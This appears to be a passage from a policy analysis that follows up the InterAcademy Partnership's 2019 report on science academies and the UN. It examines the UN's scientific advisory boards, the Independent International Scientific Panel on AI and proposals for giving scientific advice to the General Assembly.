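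Young academies have gained a more formal place in IAP. The Global Young Academy's *A call to action on the UN SDGs for young academies* publicised the report to them in 2019, and in December 2025 IAP admitted 11 young academies in a new category of "Young Affiliates". This is close to what the working group wanted, but it came more than six years later, and IAP's co-presidents attributed it to the importance of early-career scientists in general. Only one of the 11, South Africa's, is an African national academy, although young academies had been spreading fastest in Africa. The African regional network has seven young academies as members, so some probably participate through it instead.

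In 2024 IAP, the Global Young Academy and the International Science Council also published a joint account of how scientific organisations are changing their evaluation of researchers. IAP describes this as part of a wider debate that had been growing for years, and it might well have joined that debate without the 2019 report.

IAP's most substantial recent project concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where IAP is an observer. None of the report's 29 recommendations mentions the IPCC. In 2025, IAP held a webinar on how the panel calls for author nominations, which had 120 participants, and another on how to review a draft report, which 111 climate scientists from developing countries attended.

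IAP also recruited "chapter scientists" with the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste and money from Wellcome, a British foundation. These are early-career researchers from the global South who will support the coordinating lead authors on the IPCC's next major assessment, due in late 2028. The organisers received 2,600 eligible applications, held 171 interviews and chose 57 people for a programme that should run for four years.

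Unlike the recommendations, this project has a funder, a fixed term and a countable result. The number of applicants also suggests that plenty of young scientists are willing to work on global assessments when somebody pays for the places. At its regional workshops, IAP had mostly asked academies to find their own time and money.

IAP has also worked on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no scientific advisory board. In 2023 and 2024, IAP and the US National Academies tested a proposed design for one, first in online discussions and then at a meeting in Trieste, where 38 experts from 32 countries discussed AI and biosecurity. The organisers, who were assessing their own exercise, concluded that the design was feasible and valuable.

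IAP's attempt to compare academies' advice with government decisions is less convincing. IAP and a consultancy compared the joint statements that academies issue for G7 and G20 summits with the summits' declarations, and found that the two were well aligned. But a comparison of themes cannot show whether the academies influenced the governments or wrote about subjects that the governments had already chosen.

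There is little evidence of what followed for the Voluntary National Reviews. The International Science Council's *Call to engage in Voluntary National Reviews* invited scientists to volunteer for the 2023 round, in which 41 countries were due to report. The invitation shows that scientific bodies were still trying to take part, but not how many succeeded. In its assessment *A Decade of Accountability*, the civil society network Forus reports concerns about limited participation and selective reporting, and asks whether the reviews are "symbolic exercises".

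Nobody seems to have repeated IAP's survey or published an evaluation of academies' part in the reviews since 2019, so there is no way to say whether more academies now take part, or whether the advice to be "critical friends" persuaded any of them. The UN keeps the governments' reports in a public database, so a researcher could at least count how many mention an academy.

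## A standing science advisory body for the UN, and the case of AI

Most of the report's 29 recommendations would help academies use channels that the UN already has, but Recommendations 1.1 and 2.4 concern a formal body for scientific advice, which the UN lacked in 2019. In Recommendation 1.1, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) asks the UN to make more use of evidence throughout its work, including by "revisiting" the idea of an independent, properly funded advisory body. In Recommendation 2.4, IAP says that it should itself campaign harder for such a body, which would draw on existing networks such as IAP and the International Science Council (ISC).

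IAP was repeating a fairly common view. It cites earlier reviews, including one by the OECD, that found a need for a permanent, authoritative and independent structure. But "revisiting" the idea only requires the UN to think about it, and IAP does not say how many members the body should have, who should appoint them, what it should cost or whom it should advise. UN officials develop policy, while diplomats from the member states make the decisions, and a body with access to one group may never meet the other.

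### The first Scientific Advisory Board

The UN had a board of this kind from 2014 to 2016, when 26 well-known scientists advised Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the heads of UN organisations, mainly on sustainable development. According to Global Memo's *UN Scientific Advisory Board Named*, the members were unpaid and served two-year terms, which the Secretary-General could extend once. When the UN announced their names, a senior UNESCO official said it was too early to tell how much the board would cost or who would fund it. António Guterres later succeeded Ban, and the board's mandate lapsed.

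IAP praises the board's short, readable reports but thinks the board never had an adequate mandate or enough money or support. Susan Avery, a member of the board, was a guest at the working group's first meeting in August 2016, when the board still existed, but IAP does not attribute any of its criticisms to her. IAP's criticisms, together with two problems it describes elsewhere, suggest eight questions to ask about any later body.

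| What went wrong | Question for a later body |
|---|---|
| UNESCO chaired and staffed the board, which some people thought compromised it | Is it independent? |
| UNESCO also paid for the board's policy team | Who funds it? |
| The board had little direct contact with the Secretary-General | Does its advice reach the people who decide? |
| Its topics tended to come from the board rather than from the UN | Who sets the questions? |
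| It relied on the in-house team instead of a wider pool of experts | How broad is its expertise? |
| Nobody outside appears to have reviewed its work | Does it have peer review? |
| IAP's own food study missed the UN's review of hunger | Does its advice arrive in time? |
| The board lapsed when the Secretary-General changed | Can it outlast its founders? |

IAP made the complaints, but it did not write the questions or propose them as a test. Its report predates both bodies discussed below.

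Some of the complaints are also tentative. IAP gives no example of UNESCO changing the board's advice, and it writes only that the work was not "apparently" peer-reviewed. IAP also wants the body to be independent and to work on what the UN needs to know. These aims conflict, because if UN officials choose the questions, they will rarely ask about their own performance.

### What IAP wrote about emerging technologies

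The report never mentions AI, but it refers several times to "new and emerging technologies", which it says bring opportunity and risk. IAP suggests that academies could be a leading voice on the social effects and governance of these technologies, and could support the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism in this area. Under Recommendation 2.7, IAP and the Global Young Academy could consider a major joint project on the governance of these technologies and their social, economic and environmental effects. IAP calls this a possible funding priority.

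IAP seems to have been ambivalent about focusing on technology. It noticed apprehension about new technologies at the UN's 2018 science and technology forum, but it also worried that the forum's focus on technology could lead to the neglect of science and data. The report's general wording is still quite relevant, because questions about governance apply to AI as much as to anything else. But that wording gave academies no particular reason to start with AI, and IAP's later exercise on the Biological Weapons Convention approached AI through biosecurity.

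### The present Scientific Advisory Board

Guterres appointed a new scientific advisory board in August 2023, more than six years after taking office. United Nations University's *Supporting the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board* (2025) describes it as fulfilling a commitment in *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the future of the UN. The board has seven eminent scholars, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *United Nations Establishes Scientific Advisory Board*, and seven UN officials. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board* lists the officials as the chief scientists of five UN agencies, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the university's rector.

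UN officials therefore held half of the 14 seats when the board began. This should help with access, since the chief scientists already work with the people who need the advice. No single agency dominates the board the way UNESCO dominated the first one. The arrangement is less good for independence, because such a board is badly placed to tell the Secretary-General that a UN programme is failing, even though it can explain a new technology to him.

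The board can draw on a much wider pool of experts. A United Nations summary (2025) lists 11 network institutions, including IAP, the Global Young Academy, the ISC and The World Academy of Sciences. This arrangement closely matches IAP's recommendation 2.4, though there is no evidence that the recommendation led to it.

It is unclear how much the networks contribute. Under the board's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), they are to "be associated and collaborate with" the board, which can include joining working groups on specific issues. An academy can therefore belong to an associated network for years without anyone consulting it. The UN's figures for the number of scientists the networks represent don't help much either, since the two-page summary gives more than 100,000 and the UNDP page for the board's trust fund gives over 200,000.

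The trust fund at least gives the board a source of money separate from any one agency's budget, which some critics of the first board had wanted. One of the board's aims is to connect the scientific advisers scattered across the UN system. The first board made a similar proposal in 2016, that any successor should begin by mapping these advisers.

INGSA's *UN Secretary General’s Science Advisory Board and Network* lists AI as one of the board's three initial priorities, along with biotechnology and climate change. But the board advises the Secretary-General and senior UN leaders, and governments have since created a separate panel to assess AI for themselves.

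The board's future is uncertain because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. He appointed the board, which he calls "my Scientific Advisory Board" in a statement published by the United Nations, and his successor can let it lapse, much as he let Ban's board lapse. The trust fund, the support from the UN's university and the 11 networks would make it easier to continue the board, but they don't oblige a new Secretary-General to do so.

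### The UN AI Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer basis, because governments created it. The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that this group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. Governments took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of September 2024, and the General Assembly established the Panel by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. There is no evidence that IAP's report contributed to this.

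More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members from any country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Members serve in a personal capacity, so IAP and other networks have no seats. However, the Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts.

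The Panel reports to governments every year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue cannot regulate anything, but it gives the Panel a fixed date and a known audience. IAP had neither for its food study. The Dialogue's 2027 session is due to take place in New York alongside the science and technology forum, where IAP has run side events.

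Governments also limited the Panel to studying the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains in its preliminary report that this excludes autonomous weapons and, where the military is concerned, the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The Panel can choose its own topics for shorter briefs within those limits. It has proposed several, including child safety and the environment, and has offered to take on new tasks from member states. This is a sensible compromise between a board that chooses all its own topics and one that waits for instructions.

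Funding is a weaker point. Although the Assembly created the Panel by consensus, the first report depended on money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. The Panel's secretariat thanks them and acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The greater risk is that one of them will stop paying, since there is no sign that they influenced the report.

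### Independence and political legitimacy

The UN has taken some care to protect the Panel from interference. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and promise not to take instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings. The UN's university employs the staff who help with editing and drafting, but they answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

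Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that scientists need independence from governments to be credible, but that governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity deal with this by giving governments a formal role. Governments help frame the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the scientists keep control of the evidence.

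The AI Panel has no such arrangement, and governments disputed this when they negotiated the resolution. Developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and governance, and more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence it. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he is close to one side of the argument. His account of the trade-off is still convincing. Governments cannot easily dismiss a summary they have approved, and the AI Panel has given up that advantage.

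In return, governments cannot water down its conclusions. Bengio made a similar case for leaving out policy recommendations. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), he told reporters that they would politicise the work and "pollute" the Panel's ability to provide evidence.

Oweke finds more agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Readers can learn about that interest through disclosure, but disclosure doesn't remove it. Excluding such people would also have a drawback, since only a few companies have trained the most advanced models, and outsiders often know less about those models.

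IAP's earlier complaint about UNESCO applies in a milder form to the Panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates and donors' money, and that governments did not want to leave the Panel's support to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, though nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies helped with the first report. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, was also a founding member of the Scientific Advisory Board, as technology envoy. The arrangement may work well, but one official now has a place in both of the UN's main sources of scientific advice on AI.

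Governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so the resolution left them out. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to settle how the Panel selects evidence, reviews drafts and handles disagreement. At the IPCC, member governments decide these procedures together.

### Yearly reports and the speed of AI

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the date set for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its members had first met in March. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They produced findings in seven areas, including the economy and human rights. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

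Three months is extremely fast for an international scientific assessment. Oweke says the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years and the biodiversity panel's takes three, and notes that these long cycles leave time for extensive review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions no outside peer review in its account of how it wrote the preliminary report. It presents the report as a basis for wider consultation with experts later. IAP's complaint about the first Scientific Advisory Board therefore also applies to this report, though the panel has a better excuse because it had little time and a fixed deadline.

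Even a yearly report may be too slow. The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be three to eight times as long by the next annual report. The Panel wrote in July that, if the trend continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By December, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

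The Panel plans to update its findings during the year and publish briefs on urgent subjects. These would be quicker than the annual reports, but Oweke points out that they receive less scientific scrutiny. Publishing faster also can't fill gaps in the research, because the Panel assesses existing studies. It could not reach confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or on productivity across the economy, and it found little evidence on whether the many existing AI rules and standards are effective.

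The Panel calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments can act on AI before they have good evidence, or wait and find that it is too late. The Panel takes this point from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first named author, Bengio, is the Panel's co-chair. It is reasonable to draw on his work, as he is among the most prominent researchers in the field, but a panel of 40 people from many disciplines ought to add to what its co-chair had already published. The 2027 report will be a better test of whether it does.

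### Advice for the General Assembly itself

Neither body gives general scientific advice to governments at the UN. The Scientific Advisory Board covers many subjects but serves the Secretary-General, while the AI Panel serves governments but covers only AI. Jessica Espey has argued for filling this gap at the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly had no chief science adviser when one of her interviewees for an earlier study asked who held the post.

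Espey and Casarin wrote their proposals in 2024, after the Assembly's then president, Csaba Kőrösi, had invited scientists to brief diplomats and a group of governments had agreed to promote the use of science there. They first propose that the president open each yearly session with four or five questions on which governments want evidence, such as how to feed everyone while storing more carbon in natural ecosystems. A body such as UNESCO or the ISC would then collect answers and summarise them by a set date.

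This would deal with two of the problems IAP had with its food study, because scientists would know the question and the deadline before they started. It could also revive an old problem if UNESCO did the summarising, since critics of the first board had objected to UNESCO's role. The ISC might be a safer choice for that task.

Espey and Casarin also want the Assembly to appoint a senior scientist to press for the use of evidence, although they accept that one person's influence would be limited. They want guidance for national delegations on consulting scientists at home, and suggest that some could bring their government's chief science adviser to New York. They propose that evidence come from every region and go through some form of peer review, and that the Assembly explain what different kinds of knowledge are good for, without ranking them. For example, large-scale scientific observations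 may be best for setting public health standards, while indigenous knowledge can be useful in conservation.

These measures look cheaper than a new panel for every subject, and they let governments choose the questions. That choice is also the measures' main weakness, because governments may avoid subjects where the evidence would embarrass them. Espey and Casarin's case study of Tanzania found that governments can ignore or discredit outside evidence that doesn't suit them.

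The Assembly also elects a new president every year, so an informal practice can disappear even faster than a Secretary-General's board. Espey and Casarin therefore want the Assembly to formalize the arrangements. They point to Benin, where a formal process for consulting outside experts kept researchers and officials in contact through changes of minister and even head of state. The Assembly, however, would need to persuade 193 governments rather than one.
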